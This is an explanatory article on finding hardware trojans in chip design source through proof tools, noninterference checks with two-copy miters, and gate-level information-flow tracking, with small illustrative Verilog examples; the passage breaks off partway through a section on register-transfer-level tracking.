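# Formal verification, information-flow tracking and proof-carrying hardware against hardware trojans

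## Hardware trojans in design source code and why testing misses them

A hardware trojan is logic that someone adds to a chip to do harm. It usually stays inactive until a rare condition occurs, and until then the chip behaves as documented. *TrojanLoC* (2025), a paper on locating trojans with language models, sorts them by whether they change what the circuit computes, leak information, deny service or degrade performance. A software update cannot remove this logic, so repair would probably mean physically replacing the chips, as *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) points out. A malicious circuit in a processor also sits beneath the operating system, whose protections do not reach it.

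It is uncertain whether anyone has carried out such an attack. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, knew of no reported incident and concluded that research on trojans rests on assumptions about what an attacker would do. The nearest case is perhaps a hidden access key that Skorobogatov and Woods found in a military-grade FPGA, a chip whose logic the customer configures. The manufacturer replied that the key was for failure analysis, but Zhang, Yuan and Xu (2014), in *DeTrust*, say it still meets the dictionary definition of a backdoor.

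### From source code to chip

A chip design begins as source code at the register-transfer level (RTL), in a language such as Verilog or VHDL. The code specifies what each register, a small memory element, holds after every clock cycle. Synthesis software translates the RTL into a netlist, which describes the same design as connected logic gates and registers. Other tools then place the gates and route the wires to produce a layout, which a foundry uses to make the chip.

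Few companies write all of their own source. A system-on-chip usually contains tens of IP cores, ready-made blocks for tasks such as encryption or memory control, and design houses buy most of them, according to Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues in *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification*. A core can arrive as RTL ("soft" IP), a netlist ("firm") or a finished layout ("hard"), so an outside supplier could insert a trojan at any of these stages. Contractors who add test circuitry often receive the whole chip's netlist. An employee can edit the RTL directly, and changing a single source file may be enough. The foundry could also alter the layout, but inspecting the source would not reveal that. In *Benchmarking of Hardware Trojans and Maliciously Affected Circuits*, Shakya, He and colleagues (2017) list seven attack models, one for each possible combination of untrusted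 parties among the core vendor, the chip developer and the foundry.

There are good reasons to start with the source code. Zhang and colleagues consider insertion at design time much more likely than insertion at the foundry, since the attacker needs no access to a factory and has more freedom in what to build. Trojans inserted at RTL are also among the hardest to detect after synthesis has flattened the design, according to *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (2026), because flattening removes the boundaries between the source's modules.

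Most proof-based methods share a threat model. The buyer has the design source, either RTL or a netlist, but does not trust the supplier and knows neither the trojan's trigger condition nor the harm it would cause. *Detecting Hardware Trojans with Gate-Level Information-Flow Tracking* (Hu, Mao and colleagues, 2016) also assumes that the core gives correct results whenever the trojan is inactive. The attacker cannot change the buyer's tests but may know all of them. The buyer normally lacks a golden model, a version of the design known to be free of trojans, because a company that had one would have little need to buy the core. Recent work on netlists makes similar assumptions. *ADVERSARIAL* (2026), for example, assumes a defender with a flattened netlist, no golden reference and no simulation records. The weakest assumption is that the source is available. Shakya and colleagues noted in 2017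 that most purchased blocks come as finished layout or in encrypted form, which leaves the buyer without readable source to run a proof on.

### Triggers and the odds of hitting one

A trojan normally has a trigger, which controls when it acts, and a payload, which does the harm. A few trojans have no trigger and are always on. A combinational trigger depends only on the values present at one moment, such as a comparator that outputs 1 when 128 input wires carry one particular pattern. A sequential trigger has memory, so it can count events or move through a series of states as the right values arrive.

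How rarely a trigger fires depends on which wires it watches as well as how many. Shakya and colleagues describe a trojan in a 10-gigabit Ethernet controller whose trigger compares only 16 bits. If those bits were independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the probability of a match would be 1 in 65,536. The actual probability is 6.4 × 10⁻²³, presumably because the trigger is attached to wires whose values rarely change.

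Suppose the trigger is a single 128-bit input value and the tester applies random inputs. Each test has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, about 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹, of hitting the trigger. The chance of at least one hit in N tests is 1 − (1 − 2⁻¹²⁸)ᴺ, which is very nearly N/2¹²⁸ for any feasible N. At a billion tests a second, a year of testing covers about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ inputs and has roughly a 10⁻²² chance of activating the payload. The expected wait is 2¹²⁸ tests, or about 10²² years.

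AES-T800 is an infected encryption core from Trust-Hub, the public collection of trojan-infected designs on which researchers test most detection methods. Its trigger requires four particular 128-bit plaintexts in order. In the code that Krieg reproduces, each match sets a one-bit state that persists until reset, so any number of other inputs may come in between. A tester using random inputs therefore needs on average 2¹²⁸ tests for each value, or 4 × 2¹²⁸ = 2¹³⁰ in total. If the four values had to come in consecutive tests, a given run of four tests would set off the trojan with probability 2⁻⁵¹².

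So the expected wait is only four times as long as for one value. But the chance of success within a realistic amount of testing is far smaller, because all four rare events have to occur in that time, and in one particular order out of 24. That chance is about (N/2¹²⁸)⁴/24, or 3 × 10⁻⁹⁰ for the year of testing above.

Besides using random inputs, engineers write tests for the functions in the specification, but a trojan's behaviour is not in the specification, and an attacker who knows the tests can pick a trigger condition that none of them produces. Even small designs have too many states to test exhaustively. Hicks and colleagues calculated that a processor with sixteen 32-bit registers and caches of 16 and 64 kilobytes has at least 2⁶⁵⁵⁸⁷² states. Checking that the tests execute every line of source code does not help much either, because the payload may depend on a combination of conditions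 that the tests produce only separately.

An attacker can also make a trigger too rare to be useful. The trigger of another Trust-Hub design, AES-T1700, is a 128-bit counter of encryptions. At a billion encryptions a second, neither a tester nor the attacker could make it fire in less than 10²² years.

### Screens for rarely used logic

Early methods for finding trojans in source code looked for logic that stays inactive during testing. Hicks and colleagues introduced one, unused circuit identification (UCI), in 2010. UCI lists the pairs of signals in which data flows from one to the other, simulates the design on its ordinary tests, and discards a pair as soon as its two signals differ. If a pair stays equal throughout, UCI marks the logic between the signals as suspicious, because a plain wire could replace it without affecting any test. Hicks and colleagues built three attacks into Leon3,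 an open-source processor, and removing the marked logic stopped all three. In *Defeating UCI*, Sturton, Hicks and colleagues (2011) searched systematically through very small circuits and found some with hidden behaviour that UCI does not mark. They built one into the same processor as a working backdoor.

VeriTrust and FANCI followed in 2013. A small circuit that Zhang and colleagues use to compare the screens shows how they differ. Its output is normally d₁ AND d₂, but when two trigger inputs t₁ and t₂ are both 1 the output is d₂ alone. VeriTrust treats every combination of inputs that the tests never exercised as free to take any value, and then looks for inputs that have become redundant. If the tests never set both triggers to 1, t₁ and t₂ are redundant and VeriTrust flags them. FANCI runs no tests. It computes for each input a control value, the fraction of rows in the truth table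 in which flipping that input changes the output:

- for t₁, 2 rows of 16, or 0.125
- for d₂, 10 rows of 16, or 0.625

A signal is considered suspicious if its inputs have low control values on average. The user has to choose the cut-off, and setting it too high flags many harmless signals for review, while setting it too low misses trojans.

Both screens flagged every trojan then in Trust-Hub. In 2014 Zhang and colleagues, from the group behind VeriTrust, showed that a designer can rework a trigger to resemble ordinary logic, so that the trojan passes both screens and still works. Sturton and colleagues had already drawn a more general lesson from the UCI case: a screen that defines correct behaviour solely from test cases will always run into difficulty, because the tests are never complete. That objection does not apply to FANCI, but an attacker can run FANCI before delivering the design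 and revise the trojan until it is no longer flagged.

### Trust-Hub and what a detection rate is worth

Both 2013 screens caught everything in Trust-Hub and then failed within a year, which suggests some caution about the collection. Its makers built it because every research group had been testing on trojans it had designed itself, so nobody could compare results. Shakya and colleagues counted 91 infected designs on the site in 2017, including encryption cores, small processors and serial-port controllers. They classified 51 as RTL trojans, 25 as gate-level and 12 as layout-level. The documentation gives the exact form and location of each trojan, and some designs come with a golden model.

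Krieg audited 83 of the 106 designs available by 2023 and found three in which the trojan worked as specified, did something malicious, stayed hidden during normal checks, and survived synthesis into hardware. Many of the trojans work as specified only in simulation of the source. In AES-T800, for example, the four-value trigger described above works at RTL, but after synthesis it is on from the moment reset ends. In many of the netlist designs, a solver found no input that could set off the trigger. All of the AES designs add files, modules or ports that an engineer would notice when comparing the core with its data sheet.

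The damage to published results depends on the method. A tool that analyses RTL can still be fairly tested on malicious code that synthesis would later break. The extra ports are more of a worry, because a leak through an extra output is much easier to spot than a leak through one the design is meant to have.

Size is a further problem. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025), in *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, put industrial systems-on-chip at hundreds of thousands to millions of nets (wires between gates), far more than public benchmarks have. They generated trojan-like patterns in industrial-scale netlists, and the machine-learning detectors they tried failed to find them. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans*, however, reports near-perfect scores on the hidden cases of a detection contest for LoRD, a method that searches netlists for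 structures characteristic of RTL trojans. The two results are compatible because a detector built around known patterns can do very well where those patterns occur, but its score there is little evidence of how well it would find a new kind of trojan.

### Proof tools on a small counter

A proof takes no account of how often a piece of logic is active. It settles whether a stated property can fail at all. The standard tools are easiest to follow on a 4-bit counter, whose RTL might read:

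```
if (reset)              count <= 0;
else if (data == KEY)   count <= 7;
else if (enable)        count <= count + 2;
```

Here `data` is a 128-bit input and `KEY` stands for a fixed 128-bit number. The specification requires that the counter never hold the value 7. The second line is the trojan. Without it, the counter runs through 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 14 and returns to 0, which satisfies the requirement. The trojan is easy to see in three lines of code, but a large core has thousands of lines, and the attacker can disguise the comparison.

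A SAT solver is a program that finds values that make a logical formula true, or proves that none exist. A tool first translates the circuit into a formula with a variable for every bit. For a single clock cycle, the formula requires that the counter hold 0 before the cycle and 7 after it, and that the change follow the rules of the design. Given the infected counter, the solver returns `data = KEY`. It can work out the key directly because the comparison amounts to 128 conditions that each fix one bit. Random testing would need around 10³⁸ attempts to find the same number.

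Model checking extends this to runs of many cycles. In the bounded form, a tool chains k copies of the transition rule and gives the solver the formula

Init(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ)),

where Init describes the state at reset, Step one clock cycle, and Bad the forbidden condition. A solution is a counterexample, a complete list of inputs that leads from reset to the violation, which the engineer can replay in simulation. If there is no solution, the design is safe for k cycles, and nothing follows about cycle k + 1.

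Nahiyan and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit that gap. The trojan in the AES-T1100 encryption core is also triggered by four plaintexts in order, and a commercial checker found it easily. When they added a 20-bit counter that delays the payload by 2²⁰ cycles, about a million, the checker missed the trojan. The change enlarged the circuit by 0.4 per cent. This is a limit of bounded model checking, although they attribute it to model checking in general.

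Unbounded model checking covers all cycles, usually with an inductive invariant, which is a condition that holds at reset and that every clock cycle preserves. The property "count is not 7" fails this test even for the clean counter, because a counter at 5 would step to 7. The clean counter never reaches 5, but a check that looks at only one cycle cannot exclude it. The stronger condition "count is even" works. It holds at reset because 0 is even, adding 2 or standing still preserves it, and it rules out 7. These three short checks cover a run of any length. The algorithm IC3, also called PDR, constructs such conditions automatically, although on a large design it may run out of time or memory before it finds one. With the trojan present, no such condition exists, and the search ends in a counterexample that contains `KEY`.

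Equivalence checking requires a golden model but no property. Behnam (2018) describes the method in the survey *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust*. The tool feeds the same inputs to both designs and combines each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 when they differ. It then joins the results with an OR. If the solver proves that the final signal can never be 1, the designs agree. For the counter, checking one cycle from equal starting values is enough to expose the second line.

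The last tool is the theorem prover, software in which a person or a program writes a proof and a small kernel checks each step. A single proof by induction on the number of cycles can show that the clean counter stays even for every width from one bit upwards, whereas a SAT solver would treat each width as a new problem. Behnam calls theorem proving powerful but not user-friendly, and someone has to supply the proof. Because checking a finished proof is mechanical, the supplier can write it and ship it with the circuit.

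The counter was an easy case in one respect, because its specification named the forbidden value. The buyer of an encryption core has no list of forbidden values, and Shakya and colleagues warn that there may always be trojans that satisfy whatever properties the verifier checks. A useful property has to rule out a whole kind of harm, such as any influence of the key on an output that should not depend on it, without referring to the trigger or payload.

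## Noninterference: the property that rules out an unwanted data path

Noninterference holds when changing a protected input of a design can never change a chosen observation. If the protected input is the key of an encryption core and the observation is a status pin, a proof of noninterference rules out every trojan that leaks the key through the pin's digital value, whatever its trigger.

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference for computers with many users. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with certain commands affects what the second group sees. Formally, if the first group's uses of those commands are deleted from any sequence of commands, every user in the second group must get the same output after the shortened sequence as after the full one. For example, suppose a file does not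 exist at the start, and the commands for creating, writing and deleting it do not interfere with a particular user. The system will then always report to that user that the file does not exist, even after someone else has created it.

An input wire carries some value in every clock cycle, so in hardware there is no command to delete. The definition changes the values on the protected wires instead. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SLED-IFV*, describe a verification task by four items:

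- D, the design in RTL
- S, the protected source, such as a key input
- O, the observation, meaning the signals an outsider can see
- A, the assumptions about the public inputs and the environment

Write Oₜ(p, s) for the value of O at t cycles after reset, when the public inputs carry the sequence of values p and the source carries the sequence s. Then D satisfies noninterference from S to O under A if

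Oₜ(p, s) = Oₜ(p, s′) for every t, and for all p, s and s′ that A allows.

Both runs must start from the same state, apart from any part of the state that belongs to S.

The result can depend heavily on the assumptions. In one of Dai and colleagues' tasks, D is Ibex, an open-source processor, S is a word in its data memory, and O is the record of its memory accesses. A processor cannot satisfy noninterference for every program, because a program may use the secret word as an address. A therefore fixes a constant-time program, one whose branches and memory addresses do not depend on secret data. Each assumption also excludes runs from the proof. If A requires debug mode to be off, a trojan that acts only in debug mode does not violate the property.

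### Security labels and the lattice

The rules about which data may go where have a separate origin in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976), which gave every storage location a security class and defined a relation specifying which flows between classes are permitted. If a program may copy a to b and then b to c, it must also be allowed to copy a to c, since the effect is the same, so the relation must be transitive. Denning argued that a value computed from a and b must have the lowest class that is at or above the classes of both. With a few further assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordered set in which any two members have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound.

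Most hardware policies need just two classes, low and high, with low ⊑ high (low is at or below high). If L(A) is the class of signal A, then

A may flow to B only if L(A) ⊑ L(B).

Low data may go anywhere, high data may go only to high places, and a value computed from both is high.

Noninterference keeps a key confidential if the engineer labels the key high and the public outputs low. It protects integrity if the engineer labels untrusted inputs high and the parts that need protection low, because the inputs then cannot influence those parts. In this second case, "high" means "less trustworthy". The survey *Hardware Information Flow Tracking* (Hu, Ardeshiricham and Kastner, 2020) gives examples of both. The ready signal of an encryption core should not depend on the key or the plaintext, and user inputs should not be able to change the key register or switch on a debug unit. Isolating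 two blocks from each other takes two such rules, one in each direction.

The lattice's labels determine which flows are forbidden, and noninterference defines what it means for such a flow to be absent. For confidentiality, S is the key and O is a public pin. For integrity, S is the user input and O is, for example, the key register. A trojan that replaces the key with one the attacker knows would violate integrity but not necessarily confidentiality.

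### Why one run cannot refute it

Engineers normally check a design against conditions that a single bad run can refute, such as "this register holds 0 after reset". But if a status pin shows 1 while the first key bit is 1, they can't tell from that run alone whether the pin is copying the key bit or is always 1. If a second run with the same public inputs has a key bit of 0 and a pin value of 0, the two runs together show that the pin depends on the key.

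Clarkson and Schneider (2009) conclude in *Hyperproperties* that noninterference is a hyperproperty, their term for a requirement on the whole set of runs that a system can produce. To see why it is not a property of individual runs, suppose that a list of acceptable runs captured it exactly for designs with a one-bit secret and a one-bit output. A design that always outputs 0 is secure, so the list must contain the runs (secret 0, output 0) and (secret 1, output 0). A design that always outputs 1 is also secure, so the list must also contain (0, 1) and (1, 1). All four possible runs are then acceptable, so a design that copies the secret to its output, with runs (0, 0) and (1, 1), would pass.

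They also point out that an implementation can leak a secret even if it meets a specification whose possible outputs don't depend on that secret. For example, a specification might let a system output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, but an implementation that always outputs the secret bit meets the specification and leaks the secret. Chip specifications leave similar choices open, for instance when they leave the value on a data bus undefined in cycles when no one is meant to read it. A core that puts key bits on the bus in those cycles would still meet its specification.

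### The two-copy miter

Standard model checkers examine one run at a time, so a verifier needs a way to include the second. Micinski, Rabe, Sánchez and colleagues (2014) proposed one solution, HyperLTL, a logic for stating properties that refer to several runs at once. The more common solution in hardware is to put both runs into a single circuit.

The construction comes from software, where Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk's *Secure Information Flow by Self-Composition* (2004) treated noninterference as a statement about any two executions of a program and checked it by composing the program with a copy of itself. Terauchi and Aiken (2005) introduced the name "2-safety" for the properties this construction can handle, which are those that a pair of finite runs can refute.

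In hardware the result is a two-copy miter. It resembles the circuit for equivalence checking, except that the same design stands on both sides. For an encryption core with a status pin it might read:

```
core c0 (.clk(clk), .reset(reset), .start(start), .pt(pt),
         .key(key0), .status(s0));
core c1 (.clk(clk), .reset(reset), .start(start), .pt(pt),
         .key(key1), .status(s1));
assign bad = (s0 != s1);
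```

Both copies receive the same clock, reset, start signal and plaintext, but `key0` and `key1` are separate inputs that the solver can set to any values. If `bad` can never become 1, the key does not interfere with the status pin. Some trojan searches use a similar circuit but give both copies the same inputs.

This is useful because `bad` is an ordinary condition on one state of one larger circuit. In the formula for bounded model checking, a state is now a pair (u, v). Init requires both halves to be in the reset state, Step advances each by one clock cycle under the same public inputs, and Bad is the condition O(u) ≠ O(v). The rest of the method works as it did for the 4-bit counter.

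Suppose the supplier has hidden this line in the core:

```
status <= (pt == MAGIC) ? key[0] : ready;
```

The solver returns a counterexample in which `pt` equals `MAGIC` and the two keys differ in their first bit. The property includes neither the magic value nor a description of the pin's normal function.

For a clean core, the verifier needs an inductive invariant that relates the two copies. A typical one requires `ready` and the encryption round counter to have the same values in `c0` and `c1`. This holds at reset, and each clock cycle preserves it as long as the next values of these registers depend only on public inputs and on each other. The invariant leaves out the registers that hold partly encrypted data, since those are allowed to differ between the copies and will. Dai and colleagues note that such proofs are often much harder for a solver than ordinary functional checks.

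The miter tests for actual influence, and a wire from the key to an output is not enough to fail it. Consider

```
assign led = key[3] ^ key[3];
```

A path connects the key to `led`, but the output is always 0, so the two copies agree and the design passes. Barthe and colleagues wanted this kind of precision because the type systems then in common use rejected many secure programs. Goguen and Meseguer had a similar complaint about methods that chain together all potential flows, which leave the user to analyse many cases that cannot occur.

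A miter can still give the wrong answer if the engineer sets it up badly. Dai and colleagues compare some observations only in cycles when a valid signal marks them as meaningful, which avoids false alarms from leftover data. The valid signal must then also be part of the observation, because a trojan could otherwise send the key by varying when that signal rises. If an attacker could read the bus while the signal is low, the check would miss whatever the core puts there. The proof is also worthless if the assumptions contradict each other, because no run satisfies them and every proof succeeds. To guard against this, Dai and colleagues also run the check on a deliberately leaky version of the miter, and they accept the proof for the real design only if the solver finds a counterexample in the leaky one.

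### Explicit, implicit and timing flows

An explicit flow is a direct movement of data:

```
led <= key[0];
```

In an implicit flow, the secret only decides which assignment takes effect:

```
led <= 0;
if (key[0]) led <= 1;
```

No statement here copies a key bit to `led`, yet `led` ends up equal to `key[0]`. Denning pointed out that information flows in such code even when the program does not execute the conditional statement. If `led` remains 0, an observer learns that the key bit is 0. A tool that followed only executed assignments would record only a constant in that run.

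The distinction largely disappears later in the design flow. Synthesis turns the `if` into a multiplexer, a circuit that here uses `key[0]` to select one of two inputs, and then into plain gates. Hu and colleagues observe in their survey that all functional flows are explicit at the gate level. This helps methods that add shadow logic (extra logic that computes a security label for each signal), because they need rules for only a few types of gate.

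A timing flow conveys information through the moment at which something happens:

```
if (start)           begin count <= key[0] ? 12 : 10; done <= 0; end
else if (count != 0) count <= count - 1;
else                 done <= 1;
```

The signal `done` rises 11 cycles after the start if the key bit is 0 and 13 cycles after it if the bit is 1, so an observer can learn the bit by counting cycles, even though the final value is the same. Denning's 1976 model excluded covert channels, such as a process's effect on system load. At RTL, however, the design fixes what happens in every cycle, so a verifier can treat timing like any other behaviour. The miter detects this flow without special provision because it compares `done` in the two copies in every cycle, and they differ in the eleventh.

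*Gate-Level Information Flow Tracking for Security Lattices*, by Hu, Mu and colleagues (2014), excludes flows through physical effects such as power consumption and electromagnetic radiation, which do not appear at the level of logic. Two copies of a design can agree on every output bit in every cycle even though one draws more power than the other.

### Correct designs that leak, and secure designs that are wrong

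Noninterference is easy to confuse with functional correctness, and with equivalence to a golden model. Suppose a core's specification requires the right result and a `done` signal within 20 cycles of the start, and the golden model always raises `done` after 11 cycles. The three checks can then disagree:

| Design | Meets the specification | Equivalent to the golden model | Key does not affect `done` |
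|---|---|---|---|
| `done` after 11 or 13 cycles, depending on a key bit | yes | no | no |
| `done` always after 13 cycles | yes | no | yes |
| `done` always after 11 cycles, but a wrong result for one plaintext | no | no | yes |

The design in the top row is correct but leaks information. The design below it does no harm, but equivalence checking rejects it because it is slower than the golden model.

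A golden model can also leak information itself. The classic method of RSA encryption squares and multiplies repeatedly, and its running time depends on the bits of the key. If the golden model uses this method, an exact copy passes the equivalence check but fails noninterference. The leak need not come from a trojan, since the designer may not have considered timing.

The bottom row matters most for trojan detection because its design contains a working trojan that noninterference from the key to `done` does not detect. The trojan corrupts a result when given a particular plaintext. An integrity property would not help much either, because the plaintext is supposed to influence the result. It would help if the trigger came from an input that should not affect the result, such as a debug port. Noninterference therefore works best against trojans that leak secrets or take control of protected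 registers, and is weak against those that corrupt a computation using only its legitimate inputs. Its main practical advantage is that the buyer needs no golden model, because the check compares the design with itself.

### Encryption and declassification

The ciphertext of an encryption core has to depend on the key. If it did not, anyone with a decryption core could read the message using any key. A miter that compares ciphertexts therefore fails even on a correct core, and the counterexample is one plaintext with two keys that encrypt it differently.

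The simplest remedy is to leave the ciphertext out of O. Hu and colleagues take this approach in their 2014 paper, where their example of a leak is a private key that flows to outputs other than the ciphertext. But removing the port altogether would be a mistake, because the time at which the ciphertext appears should still not depend on the key. For AES and RSA cores, the properties listed in the 2020 survey allow the key to affect the ciphertext's value but forbid any timing flow to it. In a miter, this means dropping the ciphertext's value from the comparison and keeping `done`.

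Declassification is explicit permission for secret information to flow somewhere. Denning's lattice has no natural place for it because the flow relation is transitive, so permission to go from the key to the cipher and from the cipher to the output pin would also be permission to go from the key straight to the pin. Goguen and Meseguer did not assume transitivity. Their policies can allow two groups to communicate only through a named channel, by requiring that nothing outside the channel interferes. They also allowed conditions on an assertion, so a permission can depend on earlier events. Rushby worked out the theory of such intransitive policies in a 1992 report, *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*. In notes published under the same title, Reid (2019) regards it as the accepted extension of the original definition.

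An engineer can build a permission of this kind into the miter by cutting the design at the ciphertext register. The downstream logic in both copies then receives the same arbitrary value instead of each copy's own ciphertext. If the remaining outputs agree in every cycle, the key can reach them only through that register. This is useful when the ciphertext passes through buffers and a bus interface before leaving the chip, since any of those blocks could contain a trojan with its own connection to the key.

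With the cut in place, the proof no longer examines what the core puts into the register. A trojan could wait for its trigger and then load the key itself in place of the ciphertext. The proof would miss this because noninterference only checks whether a value depends on the key. The raw key and a correct ciphertext both do, and the permission covers both. Jain and Guin (2020), in *A Novel Tampering Attack on AES Cores with Hardware Trojans*, describe a subtler trojan that changes the encryption so that the attacker can compute the key from the ciphertext.

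The position of the cut determines where a trojan can leak the key undetected. If the engineer places the cut at the chip's output port, any logic between the key and the port can leak the key without violating the property. If the cut is at the output of the encryption unit, the proof rules out a bypass around the unit but misses a trojan inside it. Ruling out that trojan as well requires a functional proof that the register holds the correct encryption of the plaintext under the key whenever the core releases its contents. For AES, the engineer can at least state this requirement without a golden model of the purchased core, because the algorithm is a public standard.

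This port still needs a noninterference check even with the functional proof. Many ways of using a cipher require a nonce, a fresh number sent unencrypted with each message, and in some designs the core picks it. If the specification accepts any fresh number, a trojan could send the key disguised as a series of nonces without breaking any functional requirement. A noninterference check detects this as long as the nonce stays in O and both copies receive the same random bits.

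## Gate-level information-flow tracking

A two-copy miter doubles the design, and the solver has to analyze both copies together. Information-flow tracking needs only one copy. It gives every bit a second bit, the taint, which is 1 if the original bit may depend on a chosen source such as a key. Extra circuitry called shadow logic computes each signal's taint alongside its value. If information from the key reaches a status pin, the pin's taint becomes 1.

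Earlier hardware trackers such as DIFT (2004) attached one tag to each word of a processor's memory and marked a result as tainted whenever any operand was. In *Complete Information Flow Tracking from the Gates Up*, Tiwari, Wassel and colleagues (2009) introduced GLIFT, which tracks taint through individual gates. They noticed that the old rule marks some results as tainted unnecessarily, because a tainted input may have no effect on a gate's output, depending on the values of the other inputs.

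### Rules for single gates

Hu, Oberg and colleagues (2011), in *Theoretical Fundamentals of Gate Level Information Flow Tracking*, gave the method its formal basis. By their definition a gate's output is tainted if changing the values of some of its tainted inputs, with the rest held fixed, would change the output. Write A and B for the values of two inputs and a and b for their taints, with · for AND, + for OR and ¬ for NOT. An AND gate then has a shadow truth table of 16 rows, one for each combination of A, B, a and b. The rows fall into four cases:

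| a | b | Inputs that may change | The output can change if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | never |
| 0 | 1 | B | A = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | A | B = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | both | always |

The bottom line holds even when A and B are both 0. Changing one of them leaves the output at 0, but changing both makes it 1. Joining the cases gives ¬a·b·A + a·¬b·B + a·b, which simplifies to

output taint = A·b + B·a + a·b.

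This formula marks the output as tainted in 8 of the 16 rows. The older rule, a + b, marks it as tainted in 12. The four extra rows are all false alarms, because an untainted 0 on one input holds the output at 0 regardless of the other input.

An inverter changes a bit's value but not what it depends on, so the taint of ¬A is simply a. The OR rule follows, because A + B equals ¬(¬A·¬B). Replacing each value in the AND rule by its inverse gives

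output taint = ¬A·b + ¬B·a + a·b,

and here an untainted 1 does the blocking. For XOR the rule is a + b. Flipping one input of an XOR gate always flips the output, so no public value can block the flow, and the older rule happens to be exact. Encryption cores mix the key into the data with XOR gates, so taint from the key soon covers most of the data path.

Each register has a taint register beside it that stores the taint of the incoming bit until the next clock cycle, so registers need no separate propagation rule.

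Suppose a circuit masks a 32-bit secret:

```
assign y = secret & 32'h00000001;
```

A tracker that uses the older rule reports 32 leaked bits. Gate-level tracking reports one, since the mask has an untainted 0 in the other 31 positions. However, the number of tainted bits does not measure how much information leaks. If a circuit copied one secret bit onto 32 output wires, all 32 would be tainted, but an observer would learn only one bit.

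The difference also affects whether a design can recover from taint. Tiwari and colleagues give the example of a one-bit counter that toggles every cycle unless a reset clears it. The counter's next value depends on its present one, so under the older rule a single tainted value would taint it permanently. Under the gate-level rules, an untainted reset removes the taint by forcing an untainted 0 into the register.

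An untainted signal has the same value in the tracked run as in any other run that has the same public inputs and differs at the start only in the tainted sources. This is because each rule leaves an output untainted only if the untainted inputs alone determine its value. The same reasoning applies from gate to gate and from one cycle to the next. If a pin's taint is 0 in every possible run, then the source does not interfere with the pin.

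### False alarms from correct rules

The guarantee is one-way, so a tainted signal may still be independent of the source. The simplest example is `key[3] ^ key[3]`, which passed the miter. The XOR rule still marks it as tainted, because the rule ORs the taint bits of the two inputs and both are 1.

A more troublesome case is the two-input multiplexer, since real designs are full of them. It outputs A when its select line S is 1 and B when S is 0, and in gates it is S·A + ¬S·B. Suppose S is tainted, while A and B are both 1 and untainted. The output is 1 whatever S is, so nothing about S gets through. Shadowing each gate separately gives a different answer:

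| Signal | Value if S = 1 | Value if S = 0 | Computed taint |
|---|---|---|---|
| S·A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ¬S·B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The taints on the two AND gates are right, because each of those values does change with S. The mistake occurs at the OR gate. Its rule treats the two inputs as independent and so allows for both being 0 at once, which cannot happen here. (If A and B are both 0 there is no false alarm, because an untainted 0 blocks each AND gate.)

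Hu and colleagues remove the error by adding a gate that the multiplexer does not need. An implicant is a product of inputs that forces the output to 1, and it is prime if dropping any factor would spoil that. The multiplexer has three prime implicants: S·A, ¬S·B and A·B. Designers normally leave out A·B, since the other two already cover every case in which the output is 1. With it, the circuit becomes

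S·A + ¬S·B + A·B,

which computes the same function. But when A and B are untainted 1s, the third product is an untainted 1, and it blocks the taint at the OR gate. The extra gate is only needed in the version from which the tool derives the shadow logic.

The remedy works for any function without memory, provided the circuit contains all the function's prime implicants. If the public inputs alone fix the output at 1, then the product of those inputs, with each 0 input inverted, is an implicant. Some prime implicant uses a subset of its factors and so contains no tainted input, which means it supplies an untainted 1 to the OR gate. If the public inputs fix the output at 0 instead, every product contains a public factor that is 0, so every AND gate outputs an untainted 0.

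### What exact tracking costs

Shadowing gate by gate takes time proportional to the number of gates, since the tool looks up one rule per gate. Exact shadow logic takes far more computation. The shadow truth table for a function of n inputs has 2²ⁿ rows, because every input contributes a value and a taint, and for each row the tool must try changing the tainted inputs. Adding prime implicants avoids the table, but an n-input function can have on the order of 3ⁿ/√n of them, so the work can still grow exponentially.

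This is probably unavoidable, because generating precise tracking logic is an NP-complete problem, according to the survey by Hu and colleagues. If all the inputs of a logical formula are tainted, the exact taint of its output is 1 if some inputs make the formula true and others make it false. Computing even a single row of the table can therefore be as hard as the problems that SAT solvers work on.

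Hu and colleagues measured the loss of precision in 2011 on a 4-bit adder. It has nine inputs (two 4-bit numbers and a carry), so its shadow truth table has 2¹⁸, or 262,144, rows. They counted the rows, or minterms, in which each output is tainted:

| Output | Exact | Gate by gate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum, bit 0 | 229,376 | 229,376 | 0 |
| sum, bit 1 | 241,664 | 245,760 | 4,096 |
| sum, bit 2 | 246,272 | 251,648 | 5,376 |
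| sum, bit 3 | 248,000 | 250,656 | 2,656 |
| carry out | 208,160 | 227,864 | 19,704 |

Gate-by-gate tracking falsely marks the carry as tainted in 7.5 per cent of all rows. These false alarms make up more than a third of the 53,984 rows in which the carry is independent of the tainted inputs. The count weights every row equally, but in a real design some rows would occur more often than others, since most inputs may be public most of the time.

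The exact table for this adder took almost 9 minutes to build, and the one for a 4-bit arithmetic unit with ten inputs took nearly two hours. The method was too slow to use beyond about twelve inputs. Gate-by-gate shadowing took under a quarter of a second for either circuit and 2.6 seconds for a DES encryption circuit with 256 inputs. The resulting logic is still large, at about five times the area of the original circuit for DES.

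False alarms also spread. Once a state machine or program counter is wrongly tainted, most of the design can become tainted within a few cycles, and the engineer can then learn nothing from the taint bits.

### Tracking at the register-transfer level

One way to avoid the multiplexer's false alarm without enumerating prime implicants is to stop breaking the multiplexer into gates. In RTL it is a single operation, and a tool can store one exact rule for it. If s is the taint of the select line, the rule is

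output taint = (S ? a : b) + s·(a + b + (A ≠ B)).

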